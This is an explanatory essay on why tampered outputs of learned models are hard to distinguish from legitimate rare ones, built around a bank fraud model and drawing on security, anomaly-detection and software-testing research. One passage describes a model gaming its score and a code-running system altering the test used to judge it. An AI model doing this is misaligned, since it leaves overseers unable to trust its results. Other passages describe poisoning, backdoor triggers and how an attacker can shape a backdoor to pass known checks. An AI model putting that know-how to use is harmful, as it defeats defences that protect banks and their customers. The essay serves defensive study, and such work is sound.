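# Why it is hard to tell a manipulated output from a legitimate unusual one in a learned model

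## Checking the output of a system that learns

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Its developers collect data, such as past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's answers fit the examples. Banks use such models to stop fraud, and hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses. Much of their value comes from finding patterns that nobody knew to look for.

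A surprising answer from a learned model can be hard to check because a legitimate unusual output and a manipulated one can look the same. A legitimate unusual output is a rare output that the model reached from authentic data by its ordinary processing. A manipulated output is one that somebody or something shaped by deliberately interfering with the data, the model, the input, the feedback or the scoring.

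In *Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications*, a white paper from the cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan School of Management, Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson (2020) compare learned systems with conventional software, whose testers feed in test data and ask whether the output is predictable, expected and explainable. If a program adds a 1.5% fee to a transfer, for example, the tester knows before the run that €200 must become €203, and if €230 comes out, she can read the code to find the error. Shukla and her co-authors argue that these checks fail for learned systems because the systems teach themselves and their designers often want them to find the unexpected.

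Because the system learns for itself, a tester cannot look up a line of code that explains its output. McGraw (2022), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, illustrates this with triangles. A conventional program contains instructions to look for three intersecting line segments, while the developer of a learned system supplies several triangles and hopes that the model solves the problem in a reasonable way. The system also searches for unexpected patterns, so the tester does not know what output to expect. A hospital that already knew every patient's correct diagnosis would not need the system, so a doctor who gets a strange diagnosis has no correct answer to compare it with. Shukla and colleagues use this case to ask whether the system has found a needle in the haystack or someone has modified it.

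Developers test learned models on examples with known answers, and they can predict and check the share of right answers. But they have no check for a single surprising answer when nobody yet knows whether it is right. Software testers faced this problem before machine learning made it common.

### The study behind the claim

The evidence from MIT consists of interviews. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems*, a working paper by Shukla, Parada and Pearlson (May 2021), reports 20 conversations in 15 organisations over four months, each lasting between half an hour and a little over an hour. The interviewees were nine managers, four developers, four cybersecurity experts or consultants, two academics and a regulator. The organisations included banks or other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and a healthcare start-up. *Trusting the Needle in the Haystack*, a conference paper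 by the same authors, presents the same interviews, and the SAI Conference's *Agenda* lists the talk for 3 March 2022.

The team used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label passages in interview transcripts, group similar passages and develop a theory from the groups. They also base the questions for each round of interviews on the previous round. The team identified seven themes in 60 pages of transcript. The first theme listed is the difficulty of telling a valid output of a learned model from a hacked one.

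That finding deserves less weight than its place on the list suggests. The 2020 white paper stated it as a hypothesis, in nearly the same words, before the team had interviewed anyone. The interviewers also put their hypotheses to the interviewees and noted who agreed. This agreement is not an independent discovery, but it does show that people in the field recognise the problem. One interviewee asked how an operator could tell a system that is "just acting up" from one under attack.

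More importantly, the study reports only the interviewees' perceptions. The researchers did not give them a mixture of tampered and untampered outputs and count how many they sorted correctly, so the study has no detection or false alarm rate. The working paper concludes that managers "cannot" tell hacked data from other data. The conference paper appropriately softens this to "may not be able to".

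The interviews are also more than five years old and concern models that predict or recommend, not the chatbots and software agents that came later. They are still relevant because predictive systems still dominate industrial use, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

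### How a learning system works, and where interference can enter

An imaginary bank has a fraud model that handles 100,000 payments a day. The model gives each payment a risk score, and the bank holds any payment above a set threshold until an analyst reviews it. The bank trains a new version every month. One day the model clears a payment of €480,000 from a business customer to a supplier the customer has never paid before. An analyst runs the payment through last month's version, which the bank has kept, and finds that the old version scores it above the threshold. The analyst must now work out whether the model has learned something or somebody has tampered with it.

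To see how many answers are possible, it helps to follow the system around its loop.

The loop starts with training data, here several years of payments, each labeled "fraudulent" or "genuine" based on investigators' findings and customers' complaints. Altering this data to change what the model learns is called poisoning. An outsider can do this without breaking into the bank's database, because the bank collects its data from outside. A fraudster could send a few hundred small, honest payments to newly opened supplier accounts, all with the same odd format in the reference line. Nobody would dispute them, so the bank would label them genuine, and the next version of the model would treat the format as evidence that a payment is genuine.

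Large volumes of data help an attacker. The people Shukla and colleagues interviewed worried that they could not check so much data arriving so quickly; one mentioned data that change every five minutes or so. In its May 2025 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) asks organisations to make sure that nobody has tampered with the data at any point in the system's life, which is hard to do.

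The training procedure then runs through the labelled payments repeatedly, shifting the weights a little each time so that the scores for fraudulent payments rise and those for genuine ones fall. Someone with access to the bank's machines could change the procedure, or edit the weights after training. The interference may also have happened long before the bank was involved. Shukla and colleagues found that developers rarely start from scratch. They download models that someone else trained or data sets that someone else assembled, often without knowing how. One interviewee asked how to know that nobody had manipulated the weights of a model downloaded from a company like Google.

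A buyer in that position has most reason to fear a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a particular feature, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. Attackers can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by changing the weights directly. Shukla and colleagues describe an attack on a model that removes raindrops from a self-driving car's camera images. The poisoned model changes how the car reads a speed-limit sign, but only when the image meets certain conditions. In the bank's case, the odd reference format could be the trigger.

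Before the bank deploys the new version, it tests it on a held-out test set of labelled payments that it kept out of training. A model that had only memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them, so the bank has to test it on different ones. An attacker who can alter the held-out payments or their labels can make a bad model pass or a good one fail without changing the model itself. After such a change, the bank could not rely on the test to judge the model.

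Once the model is processing new payments, an attacker can leave the system alone and alter the input instead. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are images. Shukla and colleagues describe how researchers from Google and New York University added noise, invisible to people, to a photograph of a school bus, after which a model classified it as an ostrich with near certainty. They also report a case from researchers at the security company McAfee in which a Tesla read a physically altered 35-mile-an-hour sign as 85. A fraudster can similarly vary the amount, time and wording of a payment until one version goes through.

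A separate component turns the model's scores into recommendations or actions. Shukla and colleagues call it the inference engine and treat it as a target of its own, along with the connections between the parts. If someone at the bank raised the threshold, the €480,000 payment would go through even though the new model gave it the same score as the old one. An analyst who compared only the final decisions would blame the model for a change made outside it.

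Finally, what the model cleared or held, and what the analysts then decided, becomes training data for the next version. An attacker can therefore influence training through ordinary use of the system. Fordham, Caswell and Diehl (2023) cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on social media in 2016 and retrained on its conversations with users. A coordinated group of users fed it material until it posted offensive messages. Feedback at a bank is less visible, and it is uneven because analysts investigate the payments that the model holds but hardly look at the ones it clears. The label "genuine" on a cleared payment often means only that nobody has complained yet, so a fraud that the model misses can train the next version to clear similar payments.

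The same gap also allows interference without an outside attacker. Training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score, which only approximates what the bank wants. If the bank scores its model on complaints from customers whose payments it held, the model can improve its score by clearing the kinds of payment in which fraud is discovered late or never. Researchers call this gaming the score, or reward hacking. An ordinary fraud model that does this has no intent, so it would be a stretch to call the result deliberate interference. But a system that can write and run code may be able to alter the test its developers use to judge it, and its output is then manipulated even though there is no attacker. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a model that rewrites its own test fits poorly into such a scheme.

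The analyst also has to consider explanations that don't involve interference, such as distribution shift, which is a change between the data on which a model was trained or tested and the data it now receives. Perhaps the bank took on several hundred construction firms in the spring, and large first payments to new suppliers are normal for builders. Then the new version, trained on their payments, may be right to clear payments the old one would have held. Shukla and colleagues recommend monitoring the data continuously, and point out that monitoring meant to catch this kind of drift can also catch tampering. But either one can set off the alarm, so the analyst still has to work out which it was.

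Shukla and colleagues concede that bad data governance can look like manipulated data, and they confuse the two themselves in their working paper. In a passage on malicious data, they cite a skin-cancer model that classified any picture with a ruler in it as melanoma. The model behaved as if someone had planted the ruler as a trigger, but it had learned the association by accident, because most of the training pictures of malignant growths happened to show a ruler.

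### Two meanings of "black box"

Shukla and colleagues attribute this difficulty entirely to the "black-box" nature of learned systems. People use that term for two different conditions, which need different remedies.

In one sense, a model is a black box if anyone can observe its outputs but nobody understands how it produces them, even with access to its weights. The bank may own its fraud model and store all the weights on its own servers, but an engineer who opens the file will find millions of numbers, none of which means "new supplier" or "suspicious".

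"Black box" can also describe a tester's access to a model. A tester with black-box access can only send the model queries and see its answers, while one with white-box access can also see the weights. Vassilev and colleagues use the terms this way when they classify attacks on a model's inputs by what the attacker knows. If the bank rents its fraud model from a vendor over the internet, it has only black-box access, however well the vendor's engineers understand the model.

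A contract can solve a lack of access by requiring the vendor to hand over the weights, but it can't solve a lack of understanding. The two problems are easily confused, as the downloaded models that worried the interviewees show. The developer has white-box access to the weights but does not know who trained the model, on what data, or what the numbers do. A claim that tampering with a black box is undetectable could refer to either problem. The distinction matters because a detection method that needs the weights is useless to a bank that rents its model but may be quite practical for one that owns it.

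### Anomalies that a model finds, and anomalies in the model

"Anomaly" has a similar double use. Shukla and colleagues write that learned systems are designed to find anomalies and, two sentences later, that detecting anomalies in such a system can be difficult. The first kind are events in the world, such as a strange payment or a rare disease, while the second are in the system's own behaviour. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, preliminary draft, December 2025) treats the corresponding tasks, using AI for cyber defence and securing AI systems, as separate areas of work.

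An unusual payment and an unusual verdict are easy to confuse in a fraud model, because the model looks for anomalies and can also behave anomalously. The €480,000 payment is unusual because it is large and goes to a stranger, while the model's verdict on it is unusual because last month's version would have reached the opposite one. A verdict can also be unusual when the payment is ordinary, as when a model suddenly holds a company's monthly rent payment.

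The bank can investigate the payment by phoning the customer and checking the supplier's account. If it finds no problem, it can release the payment. The analyst still does not know why the model's output changed, and the model will assess another 100,000 payments tomorrow.

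## Unusual, wrong and manipulated are different properties

An output of the bank's fraud model is unusual only relative to a reference distribution, which records how often each kind of output occurs in a chosen collection of cases. For example, the model might clear a first payment of €480,000 to a new supplier once in 100,000 payments across all the bank's customers, but once in 50 among its construction firms.

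An output is wrong when it doesn't match the truth. If the model clears a fraudulent payment, that output is wrong no matter how common such outputs are. The bank may not learn the truth until the customer complains months later, or it may never learn it.

Whether an output is manipulated depends on how it came about. Two payments of the same amount can receive the same score and verdict even though an untouched model scored one and a poisoned model scored the other.

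The three properties combine in eight ways, and all eight can occur at the bank. In the table, the trigger is again the odd reference format.

| Unusual | Wrong | Manipulated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | The model clears a household's weekly grocery bill. |
| no | yes | no | It clears a €60 purchase by a card thief who happens to shop where the owner does. |
| yes | no | no | It clears a builder's honest first payment of €480,000 to a crane supplier. |
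| yes | yes | no | It holds a company's monthly rent because the landlord has changed banks. |
| no | yes | yes | It clears a €180 fraud that carries the trigger. |
| yes | yes | yes | It clears a €480,000 fraud that carries the trigger. |
| no | no | yes | It clears an honest €150 payment that it would have held without the trigger. |
| yes | no | yes | It clears an honest €300,000 payment that it would have held without the trigger. |

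Any check triggered only by unusual outputs will miss a manipulated output that looks ordinary. A thief with a working backdoor can take €180 at a time instead of €480,000 at once. Each clearance then looks like tens of thousands of others, so analysts have no reason to open it.

A manipulated output is even harder to notice when it is correct, because checking it against the right answer does not reveal the manipulation. Suppose an honest customer writes his references in the trigger format. The poisoned model clears a payment that the untouched model would have held, and the bank phones him and confirms that the payment is genuine. The bank then records a success for the new version, so the backdoor raises the model's measured accuracy.

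Most unusual outputs are not caused by manipulation, just as rare examples in training data can be among the most valuable. A search for rare outputs can therefore detect manipulation only to the extent that the rare outputs and the manipulated ones are the same.

### Rarity depends on the description

How rare a value is depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose 99% of the bank's payments lie between €1 and €10,000 and the other 1% between €10,000 and €1 million. The lower range then holds about 9,800 times as many payments per euro as the upper one, so €480,000 falls in a nearly empty region far from most payments. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase, the lower range covers four steps and the upper range two, and the lower range holds only about 50 times as many payments per step. If the bank replaces each amount with its percentile, all values are equally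 likely, because every percentile band holds 1% of the payments.

As many payments fall between the 50th and 50.5th percentiles as between the 99.5th and the 100th, so the frequencies alone do not justify treating a payment as suspicious because it lies near the top of the scale. To do that, the bank has to add the assumption that fraudsters prefer large sums, which may well be sensible.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general argument. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a method should flag the same cases after any continuous, reversible change in how the data is represented. Methods that flag points of low density violate this principle. Density is probability per unit of space, so a change that stretches the space around a point tenfold divides the density there by ten.

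They then prove how far rewriting the features can change the densities. With several features, one can replace the first by its percentile, the second by its percentile among cases that share the first, and so on. The resulting distribution is flat, so density no longer ranks any case above another. Within mild limits, one can also choose a density for every point and produce exactly those densities by stretching a single feature. This could give the most common payments the lowest densities. With two or more features, a rewriting can even swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

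To show that such cases need not be exotic, Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of mostly nearly black pixels, in which the few white ones stand out to the eye. A perfect density model, however, would flag only the pixels of a particular dark grey.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that, to their knowledge, people rarely design features to mislead density-based methods. Their proofs show that these methods can't be guaranteed to work, but don't establish how well they work in units that people chose for good reasons. Measuring in euros, for example, reflects some knowledge of what matters, because the bank's losses are in euros. But they also point out that a malicious person could use their construction to control what a detector flags without modifying the learned model. At the bank, whoever maintains the software that turns raw payments into features could do this.

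They suggest scoring each case by the ratio of two densities, one for normal cases and one for a background distribution that represents the anomalies. Rewriting the data in a way that stretches the space divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the bank must then state explicitly how it expects anomalies to look.

### Foreign data with high likelihood

An earlier experiment had undermined the idea that unfamiliar data receive low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can often calculate a density, or likelihood, for any new input. They trained one model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

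They expressed likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits the higher likelihood, at 1.833 bits against 2.958 for clothing. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles the higher likelihood.

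Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) observe that typical cases need not fall in the region of highest density. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it will practically never occur, because nearly all the sequences that occur contain about 600 heads. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that a model can give foreign images a high density over a region so small that its total probability is negligible. This happens only when the foreign data are simpler than the training data, which would explain why the effect disappears when the two datasets are swapped.

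Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to model error instead. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, even with infinitely many draws, so its true density there should be zero and the model's estimate is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical, because even the slightest random noise in the images would give both distributions positive density everywhere.

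The bank does not need to settle this dispute. Thieves use the same payment form as its honest customers, and often the same amounts, so the two sources of payments plainly overlap. Zhang and colleagues prove that when two sources overlap, no test of single cases can be free of error.

They also prove that any score a detector might use is useless against some alternatives. Suppose the bank sorts legitimate payments into groups of equally rare kinds. A thief picks each group as often as honest customers do, but always sends the same kind of payment within a group. Her payments have the same spread of rarity scores as theirs, so the detector does no better than guessing, even though her payments come from a different source. Another score might catch her but would miss some other thief. Zhang and colleagues conclude, much as Le Lan and Dinh do, that a designer has to specify which alternatives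 matter.

The best news for the bank is that its payments come as tables with a few dozen columns. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) found that likelihood usually works on tables. They trained a generative model on the normal rows of 47 datasets and ranked new rows by likelihood. The ranking did worse than chance on only one dataset, where most of the 13 rival methods did too. Its average AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random anomalous row as more anomalous than a random normal one, was 0.86, the highest of all the methods.

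Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features and how closely they are related. Most of their tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and neighbouring values tend to be correlated. They tested a model trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs, and its AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.08 to 0.35 when they compressed the images from 1,024 components to 30. This large rise fits their explanation, but 0.35 is still worse than guessing, which scores 0.5.

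The failures on images are therefore weak evidence against density checks on payments. But the anomalies in the 47 datasets existed before Kim and colleagues built their detector, so nobody had designed them to evade it. A fraudster would design payments to do so.

### Detecting foreign inputs in 2025 and 2026

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Many methods use an existing classifier instead of a density. They flag an input if the classifier's prediction is uncertain, or if its internal representation of the input is far from those of the training examples.

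Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement shows where an input came from. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, because it never had to learn what aeroplanes look like. In one of their tests, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had nearly the same internal representations for dogs as for cats. A method that measured distance between representations detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

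Li and colleagues' results on ambiguous photographs come closest to the analyst's problem. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, show several objects and could reasonably carry several labels. They come from the same source as the training data, so they are legitimate, but classifiers are unusually uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty-based methods to separate these photographs from foreign ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, such methods missed an average of over 60% of foreign images at a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar ones.

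Larger models did better but did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of both familiar and foreign images. No real detector has that advantage, yet even with the largest model they tried, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which goes a little too far, since their classifier could only draw straight boundaries and a more flexible one might do better.

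Training the model on examples of foreign inputs also has limits. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" class to a classifier, and it worked only when later foreign inputs resembled the training examples. Fraud investigators have many examples of known fraud types but far fewer of tampering with a model, and an attacker can choose a method that none of the examples cover.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still treats the high likelihood of foreign data as a problem that needs better methods. It criticises earlier repairs for reducing everything to one or a few numbers per input. Its own method keeps more of the model's internal detail and tests batches of inputs instead of single ones.

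### An upper limit on any detector

Batches help because a single output may carry very little information. A detector's hit rate is the share of manipulated outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate outputs it flags. The gap between these rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of manipulated and legitimate outputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

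The proof takes one step. "The detector flags this output" is itself an event. Among manipulated outputs its probability is the hit rate, and among legitimate outputs it is the false-alarm rate. These two probabilities cannot differ by more than the largest difference for any event, so:

hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

Suppose a detector's only input is the fraud model's verdict, and the model clears 99% of payments when nobody interferes and 100% of those that carry the trigger. The distance between the two distributions of verdicts is then 0.01. A detector that flags every cleared payment catches all the manipulated outputs but also flags 99% of the legitimate ones, and no other rule achieves a bigger gap between those two rates.

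Suppose the detector also sees the amounts and recipients, and the distance grows to 0.05. If the bank tolerates false alarms on 1% of legitimate outputs, the detector catches at most 1% + 5% = 6% of the manipulated ones. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) works through the same numbers for software that tries to spot machine-written student essays. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) notes that a detector can reach the limit if it knows both distributions and flags the outputs that are likelier under manipulation. The paper also restates the limit as a ceiling on AUROC, which is about 0.55 for a distance of 0.05.

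The 0.05 figure is an assumption, and nobody knows the true distance for a real bank. Garland likewise presents his numbers as illustrations. An attacker can shrink the distance by imitating honest payments, but she then has to steal in ordinary amounts.

The limit applies to whatever the detector sees. An analyst who also looks at the customer's history, last month's score or the model's internal processing is comparing richer distributions, and the extra information can increase the distance between them but never reduce it. So when the distance between the output distributions is small, manipulation may still be detectable, but the analyst needs to look at more than the output.

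Garland adds a complication that applies to both universities and banks. Every student writes differently, so there is no single distribution of honest essays, and the examiner usually doesn't know how a given student writes. Suppose 10% of students write in a way that lies within 0.05 of machine output. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays, or at least 7.5% of all honest essays. Better engineering cannot remove these false alarms, but knowing more about each student can. A bank with years of a customer's payments is therefore better placed than an examiner with one essay.

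Chakraborty and colleagues are more optimistic about cases where the detector can examine many outputs from one source, because small differences add up. The number of outputs needed grows in proportion to 1 divided by the square of the distance. For a distance of 0.05, that means roughly 400 outputs, times a factor that rises with the accuracy required, so the approach doesn't help with a single theft of €480,000. The calculation also assumes that the outputs are independent and all come from the same source, while at the bank a few manipulated outputs are mixed in with 100,000 others. Analysts would first have to group the payments in a way that gathers the manipulated ones together, for instance by recipient or reference format.

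### When manipulation is rare

Even a detector far better than these limits would allow can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of the day's 100,000 outputs are manipulated, and the detector flags 90% of manipulated outputs and 1% of legitimate ones. It then flags 9 manipulated outputs and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so about 0.9% of the alarms the analysts receive are true.

The 90% is the chance of an alarm given manipulation, and the 0.9% is the chance of manipulation given an alarm. People who forget how rare manipulation is can easily mistake one for the other, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies this reasoning to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. It concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance, and that the rate they need may in some cases be too low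 to achieve.

Catching all 10 manipulated outputs would hardly help the bank, because only 10 of about 1,010 alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true at a 90% hit rate, the detector could raise only 9 false alarms among the 99,990 legitimate outputs, a rate of about 0.009%. By the limit on detectors, this combination is possible only if the total variation distance is at least about 0.9.

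Existing detectors fall far short of this. If the bank's detector did no better than the uncertainty-based methods that Li and colleagues tested on images, with a hit rate below 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would raise about 5,000 alarms a day, and fewer than 4 would be true. Kim and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.86 on tabular data is weak evidence about performance at a false-alarm rate of 0.009%, because AUROC averages over all thresholds.

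An alarm still raises the chance of manipulation from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 100. Whether that justifies an investigation depends on what the investigation and a missed theft would cost. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, applying it only to the 1,009 flagged outputs would leave about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones. Such independence is hard to achieve, because two detectors that both react to large payments to new suppliers will raise many of the same false alarms. The €480,000 payment to the crane supplier, for example, will probably set off both.

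## Testing when the expected result is unknown

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether the output for a given input is correct. A pocket calculator can serve as the oracle for the bank's fee program, but on the day the bank has to decide about the €480,000 payment, it has no oracle for the fraud model's output.

*On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning a way to check whether its output is correct, or if using the oracle would be too difficult in practice. Testers call this the oracle problem. It affects programs that people write to find answers they don't have, and programs that produce more output than anyone can check. A fraud model that gives 100,000 verdicts a day has both problems. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes learned systems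 as a particularly bad case.

### The auditor's prepared transactions

Auditors use the test-data method for systems that have an oracle. The auditor makes up transactions, works out beforehand what the system should do with each, runs them through the client's system and compares the results. For the fee program, she might prepare a transfer of €200, which must become €203, and a transfer from a closed account, which the system must refuse. If a programmer has secretly raised the fee to 1.6% and keeps the difference, the first transaction comes back as €203.20.

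The method works because a written rule determines the expected result for every transaction, including those nobody has tried. The auditor can therefore invent any test case, and every deviation from the expected result is a fault that somebody has to explain.

The bank can still use this method on the conventional code around its model. Suppose the model scores payments from 0 to 100 and the bank holds anything above 70. A tester can feed a score of 75 straight into the component that makes the decisions and expect a hold. If someone has quietly raised the threshold to 80, this test will reveal the change.

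No rule determines what score the model itself should give a builder's first payment to a crane supplier. The closest thing to the auditor's prepared transactions is the held-out test set of payments with known labels. Seca (2021) writes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that the data are the oracle in machine learning. But a label only records what happened with one payment and doesn't determine the right answer for the next.

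A mismatch is also much weaker evidence of manipulation. If the model gets 99.5% of its test payments right, the bank expects five errors in every thousand. A tester who finds a wrong answer can't tell from the answer alone whether it is one of these ordinary errors or somebody caused it.

### Why labels make a poor oracle

Labels arrive late. If most fraud complaints come in within three months, the newest payments with settled labels are three months old, and the bank has trained about three more versions of the model since. Zhang, Harman and their co-authors warn that test data usually fail to represent future data fully, so they recommend testing after deployment as well. One way is to split customers between the old and new versions and compare the results. But the bank would be comparing the number of frauds, so it would have to wait the same three months for complaints to come in.

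People also disagree about labels. Seca gives the example of a photograph of a bucket of oranges. If the test set accepts only "bucket", a model that answers "oranges" is marked wrong. The bank has similar cases. When a con artist talks a customer into sending money, the customer authorises the payment, so one investigator may label it fraudulent and another genuine. Some customers also dispute purchases they really made.

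Labels that come from the model's own feedback distort the test set as well as the training data. Suppose 1,000 cleared payments enter the test set as "genuine", but five were frauds that nobody noticed. A new version that catches all five is marked wrong five times, while a version that misses them again is marked correct. The test therefore favors the version that still misses these frauds, which helps anyone exploiting that weakness.

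### Changing the input and watching the score

Without a full oracle, testers can use partial oracles, which are checks that can expose some wrong outputs even when the right one is unknown. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles in general as useful but fallible. An oracle can miss a problem, passing a program that did something wrong, or raise a false alarm, failing one that behaved properly. Here, the miss to worry about is passing a manipulated output, and the worst false alarm is failing a legitimate unusual one.

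Metamorphic testing can be used when a tester knows how the output should respond to a change in the input but not what the output should be. A metamorphic relation is a rule that a particular change in the input should leave the output unchanged or move it in a known direction. Seca lists 21 relations for learned systems. Some require retraining. For example, the tester adds a column with the same value in every row to the training data, retrains the model and checks that the predictions stay the same. Others need only new queries, so a bank that rents its model can test them too.

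Suppose the €480,000 payment has the odd reference format and the new version gives it a score of 22. The analyst writes down two relations before running anything. Rewriting the reference in an ordinary format, with the same invoice number, should leave the score within two points of 22. Making the supplier's account three years old instead of three weeks should not raise the score. She chose the two-point tolerance by rewriting the references of several hundred old payments, whose scores under last month's version rarely moved more than that.

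| Payment sent to the model | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| The original payment | unknown | 22 |
| The same payment with an ordinary reference | 20 to 24 | 84 |
| The same payment with an older supplier account | 22 or less | 21 |

The second row breaks its relation. This shows the analyst that the model cleared the payment because of how somebody typed the reference, even though the analyst doesn't know the right score. The bank therefore has a good reason to hold the payment.

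But she hasn't shown that anyone tampered with the model. Perhaps many construction firms use the same accounting program, which writes references in this format, and the model has learned that their large payments are usually honest. She can test this by taking 500 payments that the model held, from all kinds of customers, and putting the odd format into each. If nearly all their scores drop below the threshold, the format overrides everything else the model uses to score a payment, as a backdoor trigger would. If only the construction firms' scores drop, the harmless explanation becomes more likely. Neither result is conclusive, since a model can also pick up a very strong association by accident.

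A metamorphic test misses any manipulation that satisfies the relation it checks. If the trigger were an amount ending in 37 cents, rewriting the reference would not change the output. An attacker who knows which relations the bank tests can also train the backdoor to satisfy them.

How often the test flags a legitimate novelty depends on the relation it checks. Seca distinguishes necessary properties, which an algorithm violates only if it has a fault, from expected ones, which it can violate just by doing something the user didn't expect. For example, a fixed fraud model with no random element must give the same payment the same score every time. If last week's payments get different scores today, somebody has changed the model or the software that prepares its inputs. Rescoring old payments almost never flags a legitimate novelty, but it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the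 model when they were first scored.

Testing for expected properties catches more manipulated outputs but also causes more false alarms. For example, an analyst might expect a larger payment never to get a lower risk score than a smaller one. But thieves often try out a stolen card with a purchase of a euro or two, and a model that learns this will correctly rate some tiny payments as riskier than larger ones. Those scores fail the test because the expected relation is based on what the bank already believes.

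### Comparing two models

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more programs that should do the same job and compares their outputs. According to Zhang, Harman and colleagues, a differential testing tool called DeepXplore revealed thousands of wrong behaviours in self-driving systems in unusual situations. The analyst used the same method on a small scale when she ran the €480,000 payment through last month's version.

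The comparison can expose interference that affected only one of the models, such as poisoning in this month's data or an edit to the new weights. It misses interference that affected both. If the bank built both versions on the same downloaded model and that model had a backdoor, the two versions may agree on every payment that contains the trigger. Poisoning that started a year ago would also affect both versions.

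Legitimate unusual outputs routinely trigger this check, because a new version that has learned something must disagree with the old one somewhere. If the two versions disagree on 0.5% of payments, the analysts get 500 cases a day, and they can't tell from the comparison which version is right.

Seca describes an experiment in which Liem and Panichella trained several image models with different algorithms and measured how much the models' predictions for each picture diverged. The pictures with the most disagreement helped them find ambiguous labels and data that are hard to model. Seca also discusses CRADLE, a tool that runs models on different underlying software and compares the predictions. Some discrepancies came from faults in the software, but others could mean that a label was inconsistent, and a person still had to tell the two apart.

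The bank can learn more by training the second version of the model on the same data from this month, minus the payments to newly opened supplier accounts. If this version also clears the €480,000 payment, the excluded payments were not necessary for that result. If it holds the payment, the analyst knows which part of the data to investigate, though the excluded payments may still be legitimate.

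### Measuring something other than the model

An independent check establishes the facts without using the model or its training data. The bank can phone the customer, look up the supplier in the company register or ask whether the crane has arrived. For a single payment, this kind of check is closer to a real oracle than any other partial oracle, and it can expose a fraud that every version of the model would clear.

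It still misses manipulated outputs that happen to be correct. The measurement can also fail. If the thief has changed the phone number in the customer's file, the bank will call the thief. A customer fooled by a forged invoice will sincerely confirm that he wants to pay it.

Checking a model against independent measurements flags a legitimate unusual output as suspect when the model detects something before the measurements do. Suppose a bank's model holds payments to a supplier because it has picked up early signs of a fraud ring. The customers are still satisfied and the company register shows nothing wrong, so the bank records the holds as false alarms. A few weeks later, complaints come in that show the model was right.

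The bank can't phone 100,000 customers a day, but it can phone customers to check 200 randomly chosen payments. Those calls would give it labels that don't depend on which payments the model held, which would fill part of the gap in its feedback. However, they would rarely find a rare attack. If 10 of each day's 100,000 outputs were manipulated, the sample would include at least one of them on about one day in 50.

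### Asking an expert

Experienced analysts know facts missing from the bank's data, for example that no builder buys a crane in the week it files for insolvency. They can therefore spot manipulated outputs that make no sense in context. They miss outputs that look ordinary, such as one involving a €180 theft, and they miss more if they tend to defer to the model.

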